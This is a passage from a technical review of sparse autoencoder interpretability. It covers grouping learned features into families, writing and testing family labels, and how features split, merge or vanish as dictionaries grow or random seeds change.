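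In a second experiment, Cao and colleagues tested finer distinctions, using features that respond to sums such as "5+3=". A method that only recognises arithmetic as the common subject would put all these features in one family. The researchers plotted each feature's activity on all 100 sums of two single-digit numbers. A feature for "the first number is 5" is active along one row of the plot. Volunteers ranked the matches for 100 features without knowing which method had produced each match, and they rated optimal transport well above the other methods.

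### When the family is one thing

Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom found families in which several features together describe a position on a scale or a circle, unlike the families so far, which are collections of separate features with something in common. They counted how often features activated on the same token in GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B, computed Jaccard similarities, and removed weak links until no connected group had more than 200 features. They then applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the few directions along which data vary most, to the activations within a group.

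One group in GPT-2 small has eight features for days of the week. Seven are active on one day each, and in the PCA plot the days form a ring in calendar order. The eighth marks weekdays that have no space before them, which the tokenizer treats differently from weekdays that do. Someone who read this feature without the rest of the group would take it for a second Tuesday feature.

One group of features in Gemma 2 2B is active on the word "of" in phrases about quantity, and its meaning depends on the features' relative strengths. The group includes a feature for "some of" and one for "all of". When the "some of" feature is stronger, the phrase tends to be something like "many of", and when the "all of" feature is stronger, something like "almost all of". Listing just "some of" and "all of" would leave out the quantities in between. Another group, of five features in GPT-2 small, seems to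 track how far a character is from the start of the last part of a web address.

Clarke and colleagues chose these cases by looking through groups for ones they could interpret, and found the Gemma groups generally less clear than the GPT-2 groups. They also stress that most features in the groups still make sense individually.

Grouping features by co-activation misses some obvious members. One Gemma group covers the number words from "two" to "ten" but lacks the feature for "one". That feature is closer to the model's general direction for number words than the features in the group are, but it is seldom active with them. Similarly, the feature for May is missing from the group for months.

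The geometry of decoder directions also suggests that the features in some families share a structure. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* compares the number of features in a cluster with the number of dimensions needed to account for 80% of their variation. The median ratio is 1.67 in Mistral 7B and 2.18 in GPT-2, so a typical cluster of ten features in GPT-2 needs four or five dimensions. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) groups features by this kind of structure. Its method, *k*-subspace clustering, puts features together if their directions lie in the same plane or other low-dimensional space, even if those directions are at right angles and have a cosine of zero. Such a group is only a candidate family, because lying in the same space does not prove that the features describe one variable.

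### False neighbours on two-dimensional maps

Researchers often display features as dots on a flat map made with a program such as UMAP or t-SNE. These programs are designed to keep similar features close together, but some distortion is unavoidable because decoder directions have hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Even with only three dimensions, four points can all be the same distance from each other, which is impossible on a flat page.

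Yan and colleagues warn that UMAP can separate similar features and place unrelated ones side by side. In one example, two features for music albums are nearest neighbours in the original space, but the map distorts how close they are. Poupart clustered chess positions using two different sets of features and plotted both results with t-SNE. The plots looked alike even though the cluster assignments were uncorrelated, and he attributed the resemblance to the projection.

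A map is therefore useful for browsing, but a researcher should check apparent neighbours against the original distances. Clustering features by their map coordinates would build the map's errors into the families.

Yan and colleagues supplement the map with a ball mapper graph. The program covers the features, in their original space, with overlapping balls and links two balls if they share a feature. By default, it shrinks the balls until none holds more than five features. One ball contains features for sugar, honey and bee, on the border between food and animals. That connection would be easy to miss on a map with one colour for each category.

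### Misfits, double membership and the number of families

The methods differ in how they treat a feature that resembles no other feature, or one that belongs in two families, as the phishing email feature does.

| Method | Features that fit nowhere | Features with two homes | Number of families |
|---|---|---|---|
| HDBSCAN | Count as noise | Get one home | Depends on the minimum cluster size |
| Graph of O'Neill and colleagues | Stay outside | Can be in several families | Depends on the link threshold and the number of rounds |
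| Lobes of Li and colleagues | Go into a lobe anyway | Get one home | The researcher sets it |
| Optimal transport of Cao and colleagues | Go into a group anyway | Get one home | The researcher sets it |
| Co-activation groups of Clarke and colleagues | Stay isolated | Get one home | Depends on the limit of 200 features per group |
| Ball mapper of Yan and colleagues | Get a ball of their own | Can be in several balls | Depends on the size of the balls |

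Cao and colleagues prove that a forced choice puts a feature in the right group if the error in estimating the feature's contexts is less than half the gap between its distances to the best and next-best groups. They recommend leaving features with small gaps ungrouped or marking them as uncertain. The phishing email feature might well have a small gap.

Researchers can also choose the number of families after clustering. Poupart grouped chess features with agglomerative clustering, which starts with single features and repeatedly merges the most similar groups, and drew the result as a branching diagram. Cutting the diagram near the top gives a few broad families, and cutting it lower gives many narrow ones. However, many of the chess features were outliers.

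Outliers, the features that fit no family, still have to be checked one by one, which reduces the labour saved. If 90% of the live features in the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary were outliers, as with HDBSCAN on Gemma 2 2B, checking them would still take about ninety of the original hundred working years. Forcing every feature into a family would leave fewer items to check, but some labels would then cover features they describe poorly.

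## How is a family label written, and how can it be tested?

A clustering program outputs each family as a list of feature numbers, which still needs a label. A labelling model can summarise the members' existing labels or describe a pooled sample of the texts that activate the members. If the family has a parent feature, the parent's label can serve for the whole family. These methods produce different errors, and ordinary detection tests miss many of them because the tests score broad labels too highly.

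### Summarising the members' labels

O'Neill and colleagues gave GPT-4o the labels of a family's members and asked for one description of the whole family. This is the simplest method, because labels are short enough that a hundred fit into one prompt.

However, a model given only the labels can't correct them. One wrong label among ten may do little harm, since it will differ from the rest. Errors that the members share are more serious. If a labelling model had called all three of the Base64 features "Base64 strings", a summary of those labels wouldn't show that one of the features responds to readable text. The labels may also leave out the reason the features belong together. A family for different uses of the word "side" could have labels about sport, geometry and medicine, and a summary of those would probably not mention the word.

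Some summaries are just lists, such as "galaxies, telescopes and dark matter". Meng and colleagues told the model that judged their reference labels to be wary of broad comma-separated lists and of vague words such as "things", "terms" and "descriptions". A family label made of such words can be true of every member but uninformative.

### Describing pooled examples

If the labelling model reads the texts themselves, its label doesn't depend on the members' labels and may capture a pattern that none of them mentions, but it does depend on which texts the model reads. Suppose one member of a family is active on 10,000 passages and four others are active on 100 each. In a random sample of 40 passages from the pool, 38 or 39 would come from the common member, and any particular rare member would be missing about two-thirds of the time. Choosing the passages with the strongest activations has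 a similar effect if one member's activations are larger than the rest. Readers would then apply a label that describes one feature to all five.

Taking eight passages from each member solves the problem for a family of five, but the same total of 40 passages can't cover every member of a family of 100. More varied samples also tend to produce vaguer labels. Paulo and colleagues found that sampling the whole range of a single feature's activations can lead to labels too broad to mean much, and passages from a family vary even more because its members differ.

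Contrasting examples can keep a label from becoming too broad. When O'Neill and colleagues labelled single features, they showed GPT-4o the five abstracts that activated the feature most strongly and some random abstracts that did not activate it. The model had to list possible topics at several levels of detail, rule out any that also appeared in the random abstracts, and state the simplest remaining explanation in at most eight words. Random abstracts will seldom rule out a topic that is only slightly too broad, so for a family label it would be better to take the contrasting abstracts from the nearest other families.

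### Using the parent's label

A parent feature already has a label, which someone may have tested, but many families have no parent. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026), Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues built hierarchies from SAEs trained on image data, using conditional activation to identify parents. The hierarchy for an ordinary SAE included only about a third of its 6,144 features.

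A parent's label can be correct and still mislead. In one of these hierarchies, a feature for "pool" is the parent of features for swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards. Most readers would expect that label to cover water but not billiards. Grandien and colleagues trace the grouping to CLIP, the image model they studied, which learned from captions and so places pictures close together when the same word describes them. One type of SAE, which has a hierarchy built into its design, had a worse problem, because its child features were almost never more specific than their parents. The researchers counted a feature as more specific if the images that activate it are more alike.

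Parents can also help with naming their children. Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CFM*, trained an SAE with 8,192 features on small patches of images. CLIP represents words and images in the same space, so a feature's label can be the word or phrase $v$ whose text vector $\mathbf{t}_v$ is closest to the feature's decoder direction. This worked well for broad features but failed for narrow ones, whose directions tend to contain only the detail that the broader features leave out. The researchers therefore add the directions of the parents before looking for the closest word:

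$$\text{label}(j) = \arg\max_v \cos\Big(\mathbf{d}_j + \sum_{i \in \text{parents}(j)} \mathbf{d}_i + \mathbf{b},\ \mathbf{t}_v\Big)$$

A child feature that adds the detail of a sail to a parent feature for boats might get the label "sailboat". But if the link to the parent is wrong, the child's label will probably be wrong too.

### Why detection scores flatter coarse labels

Suppose a family has five features for different kinds of encoded text and the label "text-encoding features". For each feature, the tester collects 20 passages on which it is the only family member active, then adds 100 random passages on topics such as cooking and football. A judge who knows only the label accepts all 100 encoded passages and rejects the rest, so the label gets a perfect detection score. But if the tester asks which of the five features was active on each encoded passage, the judge has to guess and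 will be right about 20% of the time.

The missing information can be measured as entropy:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of the family's passages that activate sibling $i$. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. With five equal shares, $H = \log_2 5 \approx 2.32$ bits. If one sibling supplied 80% of the passages and the other four supplied 5% each, $H$ would be 1.12 bits. A judge who always named the most common sibling would then be right 80% of the time without reading anything, so the baseline for this test is that sibling's share.

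Suppose a single feature is active on 0.1% of passages, but its label fits 1% of them. Of 100 random passages that don't activate the feature, about one will fit the label, which gives a detection score of about 0.995. But in ordinary text, nine out of ten passages that fit the label don't activate the feature. The same arithmetic applies to a family and its label.

Low scores are hard to interpret because, as *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) points out, when a feature is inactive on a text that fits its label, either the label is wrong or the feature has failed to respond to something it should cover. The paper's test avoids this problem by not using a label. A language model reads texts that activate the feature and writes similar ones, and the score is the fraction of new texts that activate the feature. For a family, a researcher could count a new text as covered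 if it activates any member, which would show whether the family itself misses texts it should cover.

### How family labels have scored

O'Neill and colleagues tested their family labels with a version of detection. They sampled abstracts that strongly activate the children and asked GPT-4o to predict which test abstracts would activate the family. The Pearson correlation measures how well these predictions match the actual activations, with 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for no relationship. The F1 score combines the share of GPT-4o's positive predictions that were correct with the share of activating abstracts it identified. The medians were as follows.

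| Abstracts | Features in the dictionary | Correlation | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astrophysics | 3,072 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| Astrophysics | 6,144 | 0.73 | 0.86 |
| Astrophysics | 9,216 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Computer science | 3,072 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Computer science | 6,144 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Computer science | 9,216 | 0.71 | 0.80 |

For single features, the median correlations were 0.85 to 0.98 in astrophysics and 0.65 to 0.71 in computer science. Family labels therefore did clearly worse in astrophysics and about as well or slightly worse in computer science.

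The comparison is uneven, mostly in the families' favour. The families contain only features that had scored at least 0.8 on both measures, while the medians for single features also include features that scored lower. GPT-4o judged the family labels, but the smaller GPT-4o mini judged the labels of single features. The choice of judge matters, because in a trial on 50 features, an older and weaker model gave much lower correlations even when GPT-4o had written the labels.

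In every dictionary, more than half of the families had a correlation below 0.8, although all their members had reached that level. Part of this drop may be luck, since each member's score came from only six abstracts and some features must have passed by chance. The F1 scores also look better than they are, because a judge who always answered yes would get 0.67 if half of the test abstracts activated the family. Two of the computer science dictionaries got 0.73, which is not much higher.

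O'Neill and colleagues found that the members of high-scoring families shared a meaning, while low-scoring families were mostly spurious and no short description fitted them. A low score can therefore be a reason to break up the family, because rewording the label may not help.

### Testing labels against similar features

The simplest way to make detection harder is to take the non-activating passages from neighbouring families. For the encoding family, these might be about cryptographic keys, file formats and computer code. If the judge wrongly accepts 60 out of 100 such passages, the detection score falls from 1.0 to 0.70. These scores are comparable only if researchers choose the neighbours in the same way.

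The negatives can also come from siblings. Suppose the tester treats "text-encoding features" as the label of just one of the five features, and uses 20 passages that activate it and 80 that activate its siblings. The judge accepts all 100, so the hit rate is 100% and the correct-rejection rate is 0%. The average is 50%, which is chance.

A family label is bound to fail this test, so its result is informative only when compared with the results for the members' own labels. The tester can show the judge a passage and all five member labels, and ask which feature is active. If the judge is right 90% of the time, the family label hides a distinction that the member labels convey. If the judge is right 25% of the time, the member labels were already nearly interchangeable, and replacing them with one label loses little. The second outcome could be common, since earlier work found that many labels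 don't distinguish a feature from others with similar directions. Features with interchangeable labels may still differ in ways that nobody has described, as A/1/1544 did before somebody decoded its strings.

Another test is to swap labels between similar features and measure how far the scores fall. O'Neill and colleagues did something close to this with eight machine-learning features from an astrophysics dictionary, giving each one the label of the most similar feature in a computer science dictionary. On average, the correlation fell by only 0.07 and F1 by 0.06. They took this as evidence that the two dictionaries share some features, but it also suggests that detection scores often change little when a label's scope changes. "Artificial Intelligence" lost nothing when it became "AI applications in diverse domains". "Deep learning" lost 0.17 in correlation when it became "CNNs and Applications",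 which covers only one kind of deep learning, and "Automation and Machine Learning" lost 0.47 when the new label left out machine learning. Harder negatives would probably help the test detect more of these changes.

These tests work best on family members that the labelling model was not shown, because a label written from a few members may not fit the rest. Cao and colleagues' caption test uses such members.

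An easier check is to have a language model rate how specific a label is. In Meng and colleagues' version, the model gives 5 to a precise and nearly complete explanation and 3 to a useful but moderately broad one, and it is instructed that similar topics are not enough. Because the model is given only texts that activate the feature, it can identify a vague label but can't determine whether a precise one also fits a sibling feature.

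### Predicting the effect of an intervention

A label can also be tested by changing a feature's activity and seeing whether the label describes the effect on the output. Paulo and colleagues call this intervention scoring. The model writes two texts from the same prompt, one with the intervention and one without, and a scorer model estimates how probable the label is given each text. The score is the average difference over many prompts:

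$$S = \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(\text{label} \mid \text{text with intervention}) - \log p(\text{label} \mid \text{text without})\big]$$

A positive score means the intervention pushes the text towards what the label describes. Very strong interventions can make the model write the same thing whatever the prompt. Such text is easy to describe, so scores should be compared only between interventions of equal strength. Paulo and colleagues measure strength by how much the model's next-token predictions change.

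To test a family label, the researcher could intervene on each member separately and score the label each time. The three Base64 features would probably get similar scores, because they have similar effects. The feature for split Hebrew characters has a different effect, so it would probably score differently under the label "text-encoding features". Detection could easily miss this difference.

O'Neill and colleagues tested interventions in a search engine for scientific papers, with 50 queries in each of the two fields. For each query, they switched off an active feature, switched on an inactive one, and retrieved ten papers before and after the change. A language model compared the two lists and tried to pick the changed features from five options. In the family version, they changed every member of the family by the same amount and used the family label as the option. The model was about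 as accurate with families as with single features.

However, turning families down worked better than the simple alternative of having a language model rewrite the query, but turning them up did not. O'Neill and colleagues suggest that turning down a whole family removes a topic thoroughly, while promoting a general topic doesn't require activating every narrow feature within it. They also tested only families with high interpretability scores, and they changed all the members of a family together, so the test could not reveal a member whose effect differed from the rest.

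### Asking people

Wittenmayer and colleagues paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to judge the links in their hierarchy. The workers judged 990 linked pairs of parent and child features and 110 random pairs with no link, with a target of five ratings per pair. For each feature, they saw the three images that activated it most strongly, with the active regions marked. They rated each pair from 1 (not at all related) to 5 (fully related). After exclusions, 158 participants remained, and most of the linked pairs got a 4 or a 5.

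The exclusions weaken this result. The researchers removed anyone who rated a random pair above 3, reasoning that they had probably misunderstood the task or answered at random. But this rule also removes people who see connections easily, and it guarantees low ratings for the random pairs, so they can't serve as an independent baseline. Random pairs are also easy to reject. A fairer study would have included near misses such as a field and a cow, which are related although neither is a kind or a part of the other. The workers also rated pictures, so their answers are evidence for the grouping but not for any label.

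The researchers also had GPT-5.5 judge which feature in a pair was broader. For pairs that people had found consistent and related, its answer matched the hierarchy 79.79% of the time. If GPT-5.5 was right where it disagreed with the hierarchy, the supposed parent's label would be the narrower of the two in about one pair in five.

In a separate task, people looked at five images for each feature and gave it a name of one or two words. The machine-written names were much closer in meaning to these than random names were, with a *p*-value below $2.22 \times 10^{-16}$. This is another easy comparison, since even "boat" would be a better name than a random word for a feature for sailboats. The results were slightly better for features that were rarely active. Wittenmayer and colleagues explain that broad concepts are harder to name crisply, which suggests that families will be harder to label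 well.

None of these tasks shows whether two readers understand a label in the same way. To find out, a researcher could ask both to pick out the passages that a family label covers. The agreement has to be corrected for chance, because two readers who each accept 90 out of 100 passages would agree on 82 of them even if they chose at random. If they actually agree on 90, Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, is

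$$\kappa = \frac{0.90 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} \approx 0.44$$

This test would be useful for an ambiguous label such as "text-encoding features". But high agreement shows only that a label is clear. Readers would agree almost perfectly about the label "text", even though it is uninformative. Automatic measures can't replace such tests, and Grandien and colleagues say their own measures don't fully capture whether a hierarchy means anything to people.

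### Labels that scored near chance

A family label is only as good as the material it is based on, and some member labels may be nearly worthless. In a small 2026 experiment, labels for 40 random features from a 262,000-feature dictionary of Gemma 3 27B scored little better than guessing.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote three labels for each feature. It based one on the five excerpts that activated the feature most strongly, and the other two on the output of a natural language autoencoder, a system trained to describe a model's internal activity in words, for the same excerpts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then scored all 120 labels by detection and fuzzing, using the ten next-strongest excerpts and excerpts that activated other features. All three labelling methods scored close to chance on average. In a third test, which compared sentence embeddings, about 40% of the labels were closer to the wrong excerpts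 than to the right ones.

For example, the first three excerpts for one feature were about Redbubble, a website that sells printed goods. One method produced a label about the word "Redbubble" and instructions for using the site. Another produced a broader label about online product listings and selling guides, which also fitted the fourth excerpt, from a shop that sells honey. Neither label fitted the seventh excerpt, a note about a software fix, or the eighth, an article about an Indian bandit. A label that fitted those as well would have to be very broad.

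These results are surprising because Paulo and colleagues got median detection scores between 0.70 and 0.83 for SAE features. They gave the labelling model 40 excerpts instead of five, and used different models and dictionaries. The features in the small experiment came from about two-thirds of the way through the network, where a feature may have more to do with what the model is about to write than with the text it has read. The tests may also have been faulty. Forty features are too few to show that a dictionary is bad, but the experiment is a good reason to score the members' labels before summarising them, since a language model can easily turn a hundred bad labels into one that sounds plausible.

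### Are families easier and cheaper to label?

One argument for clustering is that classifying groups should take less work than explaining single features. Some examples support this, such as an HDBSCAN cluster in GPT-2 small whose 11 features seem unconnected when read separately but make sense as a group. However, this cluster was not chosen at random and has no score. O'Neill and colleagues' results are evidence against the argument, because their family labels usually predicted activity no better than single-feature labels did, even though the family labels had the better judge and the better features.

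Classifying a family is easier mainly because the answer contains less information. Picking one of 12 million equally likely features takes about 23.5 bits, while picking one of 120,000 families of 100 takes about 16.9. The 6.6-bit difference is the information the reader would need to identify the feature within its family.

The savings depend on how the labels are written and tested. At Paulo and colleagues' price of $200 per million labels, labelling 12 million features would cost $2,400 and labelling 120,000 families would cost $24. If family labels are summaries of their members' labels, though, the members' labels must come first, and the total would be $2,424. Writing family labels from pooled excerpts avoids the cost of labelling every feature, though the prompts for large families would be longer. The saving is larger for detection scoring, which would cost about $700 for the families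 compared with $70,000 for all the features.

Checking every family for the distinctions its label hides would use up most of this saving. Asking a judge to name the active sibling on 20 passages per feature would take 240 million judgements. At the price of detection, that would cost at least $14,000, and probably considerably more because every prompt would have to include 100 member labels. Testing a random sample of 1,000 families instead would cost about $120, plus the cost of the longer prompts.

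## What happens to a family when the dictionary grows?

A label describes a feature of one dictionary, and researchers often train a larger dictionary on the same model later. Some of the old features reappear almost unchanged, while others are replaced by several narrower features. The larger dictionary also has features with no counterpart in the old one. Researchers disagree about how common each outcome is, and therefore about how long a label stays useful.

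### Mathematics features that split and merge

Unlike the Base64 features, the mathematics and physics features in the same one-layer model did not fit neatly under one parent. The 512-feature dictionary has three features for tokens in technical writing, which Bricken and colleagues traced through larger dictionaries using masked cosine similarity. They treated each feature's activations as a list of numbers and computed the cosine between two lists twice, once on the tokens where the first feature is active and once on the tokens where the second is, then used the larger result.

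Suppose a broad mathematics feature has an activation of 2 on 100 tokens, and a topology feature has an activation of 2 on four of those tokens. The cosine between their activations over all tokens is only 0.2. Over just the four topology tokens, the cosine is 1, which correctly shows that the topology feature lies within the mathematics feature.

Bricken and colleagues linked two features if this measure exceeded about 0.4. The links did not form a tree, because features from one dictionary both split and merged to form the features of the next. Assigning each new feature to a single parent would therefore lose some of the links. The graph is good evidence that a feature can have two parents, but the researchers chose the threshold partly to keep the graph small enough to draw, so it is poor evidence of how many features do.

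The narrower features also make narrower predictions. In the smallest dictionary, a feature for "the" in mathematical prose makes words such as "denominator" and "theorem" more likely. A machine-learning version in a larger dictionary promotes "dataset" and "classifier", and one for abstract algebra promotes "quotient" and "subgroup". The label "mathematical prose" still fits all of them, but a reader can no longer use it to predict which words each feature promotes.

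A feature in a small dictionary can also look simpler than the family it summarises. Bricken and colleagues found features that seemed to be active on every instance of one token, such as "P" at the start of a word. Larger dictionaries have many "P" features, which are active in different contexts and affect the output differently. The label "the letter P" was accurate, but it made the original feature look trivial because it didn't show this variety.

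### San Francisco in three dictionaries

Templeton and colleagues saw the same kind of splitting in Claude 3 Sonnet. Their 1-million-feature dictionary has one feature for San Francisco, the 4-million-feature dictionary has two, and the 34-million-feature dictionary has eleven.

Scaling Monosemanticity also explores the neighbourhoods of individual features, measuring closeness by the cosine between decoder directions. The nearest neighbours of the Golden Gate Bridge feature include features for Alcatraz and the Presidio, two other places in San Francisco. Features for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite National Park are further away, and features for tourist destinations in other countries, such as the Isle of Skye, are further still.

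Some neighbourhoods divide into clusters more clearly than others. The neighbourhood of an immunology feature has separate clusters for weakened immune systems, particular diseases and vaccines, and a distant cluster for legal and social immunity. The neighbourhood of a feature for inner conflict has no clean clusters, although one part is about trade-offs and another is about guilt and reluctance. A family label for this second neighbourhood would depend heavily on where the researcher drew the boundary.

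Some features near the San Francisco features did not come from splitting. The two larger dictionaries have a group of earthquake features nearby, but the smallest has no equivalent there, and its closest features seem unrelated. A program that gave every new feature the label of its nearest old one would therefore mislabel the earthquake features.

### How rare a concept can a dictionary include?

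To find out which concepts the dictionaries cover, Templeton and colleagues gave the model a phrase such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and took the five features most active on the last token. Claude 3 Sonnet wrote a label for each feature, and a person judged whether any label referred specifically to the concept. For Feynman, a label about mid-20th-century physicists in general did not count.

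Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but even in the largest dictionary, the researchers found features for only about 60% of them. A family could therefore be accurately labelled "London boroughs" and still be missing many of the boroughs.

Whether a concept had its own feature depended on how often it appeared in the training text. The researchers tested 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories, which were chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. A concept became more likely than not to have a feature at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of live features. The third and fourth columns of this table follow from that rule and the share of dead features in each dictionary.

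| Dictionary | San Francisco features | Live features | Approximate frequency needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 | 1.0 million | Once in 1 million tokens |
| 4 million | 2 | 2.7 million | Once in 2.7 million tokens |
| 34 million | 11 | 12 million | Once in 12 million tokens |

By the same rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live features. The rule comes from concepts with unambiguous one-word names, so it may not hold for abstract ones. A missing feature also doesn't prove that the information is missing. Templeton and colleagues point out that features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City.

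### Telling new features from split ones

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) introduced stitching, a way to separate new features from split ones. The method inserts features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one and measures the change in reconstruction error.

In an invented example, the activation vector is (4, 3), where the first number represents San Francisco and the second represents earthquakes. The small dictionary has only a San Francisco feature, so it produces (4, 0), with a squared error of 9. Adding an earthquake feature with an activation of 3 removes the error. Adding a second San Francisco feature with an activation of 4 instead changes the reconstruction to (8, 0) and raises the error to 25. Leask and colleagues call the earthquake feature novel. The second San Francisco feature is a reconstruction feature,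 which repeats information that the small dictionary already has.

Testing every combination of features would take too much computing, so they compared decoder directions instead. A feature in the larger dictionary counts as novel if its cosine similarity with every feature in the smaller one is below a threshold. They set the threshold at 0.7 for eight dictionaries of GPT-2 small, with between 768 and 98,304 features, and at 0.4 for two dictionaries of Gemma 2 2B.

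A researcher can swap in the reconstruction features but can't simply add them. Leask and colleagues linked every pair of features above the threshold and replaced each connected group from the small dictionary with the matching group from the large one. They moved in steps from 768 features to 12,288 by adding novel features and then swapping groups. Both kinds of step improved reconstruction on average. Adding features increased the number active at once, while swapping reduced it.

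Novel features show that small dictionaries leave some information out altogether. A small dictionary can therefore only partly summarize a large one, because it has no entry for the missing concepts. The number of novel features is less certain, because it depends on the threshold. A feature whose best match has a cosine similarity of 0.5 would be novel in GPT-2 but a reconstruction feature in Gemma.

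### Features made of other features

Researchers had hoped that a large enough SAE would find a model's canonical units, which Leask and colleagues define as a unique and complete set of indivisible features. Stitching showed that small dictionaries are incomplete, and it also raised doubts that the features of large ones are indivisible. Some reconstruction features had high cosine similarity with several features of the smaller dictionary, which suggests that they combine those features.

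Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can have six features, one for each colour and each shape, and a blue square activates two of them. A larger dictionary can have nine features, one for each combination, and a blue square activates only one. The sparsity penalty favours the larger dictionary, although the larger dictionary adds no information. Its "blue square" feature belongs equally to the blue family and the square family, as expected from the links between mathematics features.

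Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second SAE, a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first. It split a feature for Einstein into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". These parts resembled features of smaller dictionaries. The researchers concluded that making dictionaries larger is unlikely to produce one correct set of features, and advised choosing a size to suit the task.

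A compound feature could therefore get a draft label from its parts. The draft would probably be incomplete. For example, "famous German scientist" describes many people besides Einstein.

### How many features return with another random seed?

Dictionaries of the same size can also differ. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order and changed only the random seed, which sets the starting weights. They paired the features of two dictionaries one to one to maximize the average cosine similarity. A feature counted as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder directions gave it the same partner, with cosines of at least 0.7.

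In dictionaries of 32,000 features on the small model Pythia 160M, 42% of the features were shared, compared with 30% in dictionaries of 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B. Among nine dictionaries trained on Pythia with different seeds, about 35% of the features in a typical dictionary appeared in none of the other eight.

Some of these unmatched features, which Paulo and Belrose call orphans, are easy to interpret. One responds to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its label had a detection score of 0.87. Its partner in the other dictionary had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 with it and responded to single characters inside longer words. A team that trained only with the second seed might never find the first feature. On average, though, features found with more seeds had better labels.

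The overlap fell when the dictionary was larger or when more features could be active at once, and rose with longer training. It was also higher between SAEs trained with a penalty on total activation than between those that keep a fixed number of features active. This may partly explain why Bricken and colleagues found more agreement in 2023, when they compared dictionaries of 4,096 features from two separately trained models. The median correlation between a feature's activity and that of its closest match was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. But they let several features share the same match, which makes their test less strict.

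The overlap may also understate what two dictionaries have in common. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely each feature was to return in an independently trained SAE. Stable features carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. Unstable features had little individual effect, and most responded to rare patterns in the text's surface form. But in a synthetic model with known true features, groups of unstable features covered the same low-dimensional space in each run, even though their individual directions changed.

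An example in a plane shows how this can happen. One dictionary has three features pointing at 0°, 120° and 240°, and another has three at 60°, 180° and 300°. Either set can produce any vector in the plane with at most two features active. Yet the closest match between the sets has a cosine of 0.5, so all six features would count as orphans. In cases like this, labelling the family is more stable than labelling its members, because a label for the whole plane would fit both dictionaries, while a label for one direction would fit only the dictionary it came from.

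### The case for stable features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that dictionaries have more in common than these results suggest. They assume that a model represents each text using a large fixed set of atomic features, with at most $K$ of them active at once. They prove that, if enough different combinations occur, this set is the most efficient exact description. Any smaller dictionary that described every text exactly would need at least twice as many active features on some texts.

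Their second result, the recovery principle, concerns dictionaries that are too small to hold every atom. Let $p_i$ be the share of texts on which atom $i$ is active, with the atoms numbered from the most common to the rarest. A well-trained dictionary of size $m$ recovers atom $i$ if

$$p_i \geq C \sum_{j>m} p_j$$

where $C$ is a constant. In words, the atom must be common enough compared with everything the dictionary has no room for. As $m$ grows, the sum shrinks and more atoms pass. Large dictionaries should therefore keep the common features of small ones and add rarer ones.

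The guarantee is weak. If $p_i$ falls with the square of the atom's rank, the number of atoms the guarantee covers grows only with the square root of the dictionary's size. It would then cover only about six times as many atoms in a dictionary 32 times larger. Peng and colleagues acknowledge this, and in simulations they recovered far more atoms than the guarantee covers.

The researchers tested the theory on two embedding models, Gemini Embedding 2 and Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B, which turn a whole text into a single vector for uses such as search. They trained dictionaries of nine sizes, from 512 to 131,072 features, on embeddings of 90 million texts. In the 4,096-feature dictionaries, 72.6% of the feature directions for Gemini and 69.4% for Nemotron had a match with a cosine of at least 0.7 in every larger dictionary. When they compared features by activity instead of direction, the figures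 were 59.7% and 66.4%. More common features were more likely to persist.

The larger dictionaries had about as many broad features as the smaller ones, but a greater number of narrow ones. In *k*-means, a standard clustering method, the clusters instead became smaller as their number increased. Between dictionaries of 16,384 features trained on different texts, 26% to 59% of feature directions matched.

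These results are compatible with those of Paulo and Belrose. About 70% of 4,096 features is 2,900, which is only 2% of a dictionary with 131,072. A stable core of common features can exist alongside a much larger number that vary from run to run. Labelling the core would be worth the effort, but most of the labels in a large dictionary would be for features outside it.

### Pet, dog and cat with one, two and three features

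The Base64 feature disappeared when its dictionary grew, which is puzzling if large dictionaries keep broad features. Peng and colleagues explain this with a family of three atoms, one each for pets, dogs and cats. The pet atom is active whenever the dog or cat atom is.

In a vector whose three numbers stand for pet, dog and cat, a text about a dog is (1, 1, 0) and a text about a cat is (1, 0, 1). What the dictionary learns depends on how many features it has available for the family.

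| Features available | Learned directions, before scaling | Is any feature active on every pet text? |
|---|---|---|
| One | (2, 1, 1) | Yes |
| Two | (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1) | No |
| Three | (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) | Yes |

With one feature, the best direction is mostly pet, with smaller dog and cat components. It reconstructs both texts as (1, 0.5, 0.5), which preserves the fact that the text is about a pet but not which kind. With two features, the dictionary reconstructs each text perfectly using a single active feature. Each feature combines the pet atom with one animal, so no feature stands for pets in general.

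A third feature is useful because real texts mix the atoms in different proportions. A page about pet insurance that mentions a dog might be (3, 1, 0). The two-feature dictionary's best reconstruction, using both features, is about (2.33, 1.67, 0.67). Its squared error is about 1.33, and the 0.67 represents a cat, which the page never mentions. Separate pet and dog features reconstruct the page exactly, with activations of 3 and 1, and the larger dictionary has a general pet feature again.

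But this solution needs two features to be active at once. If the SAE allows only one, it can use the third feature for a direction such as (3, 1, 0), which splits the dog texts further and leaves the family without a pet feature. A parent feature can therefore be missing because the dictionary is too small or because the SAE allows too few features to be active at once.

### A parent that disappeared and came back

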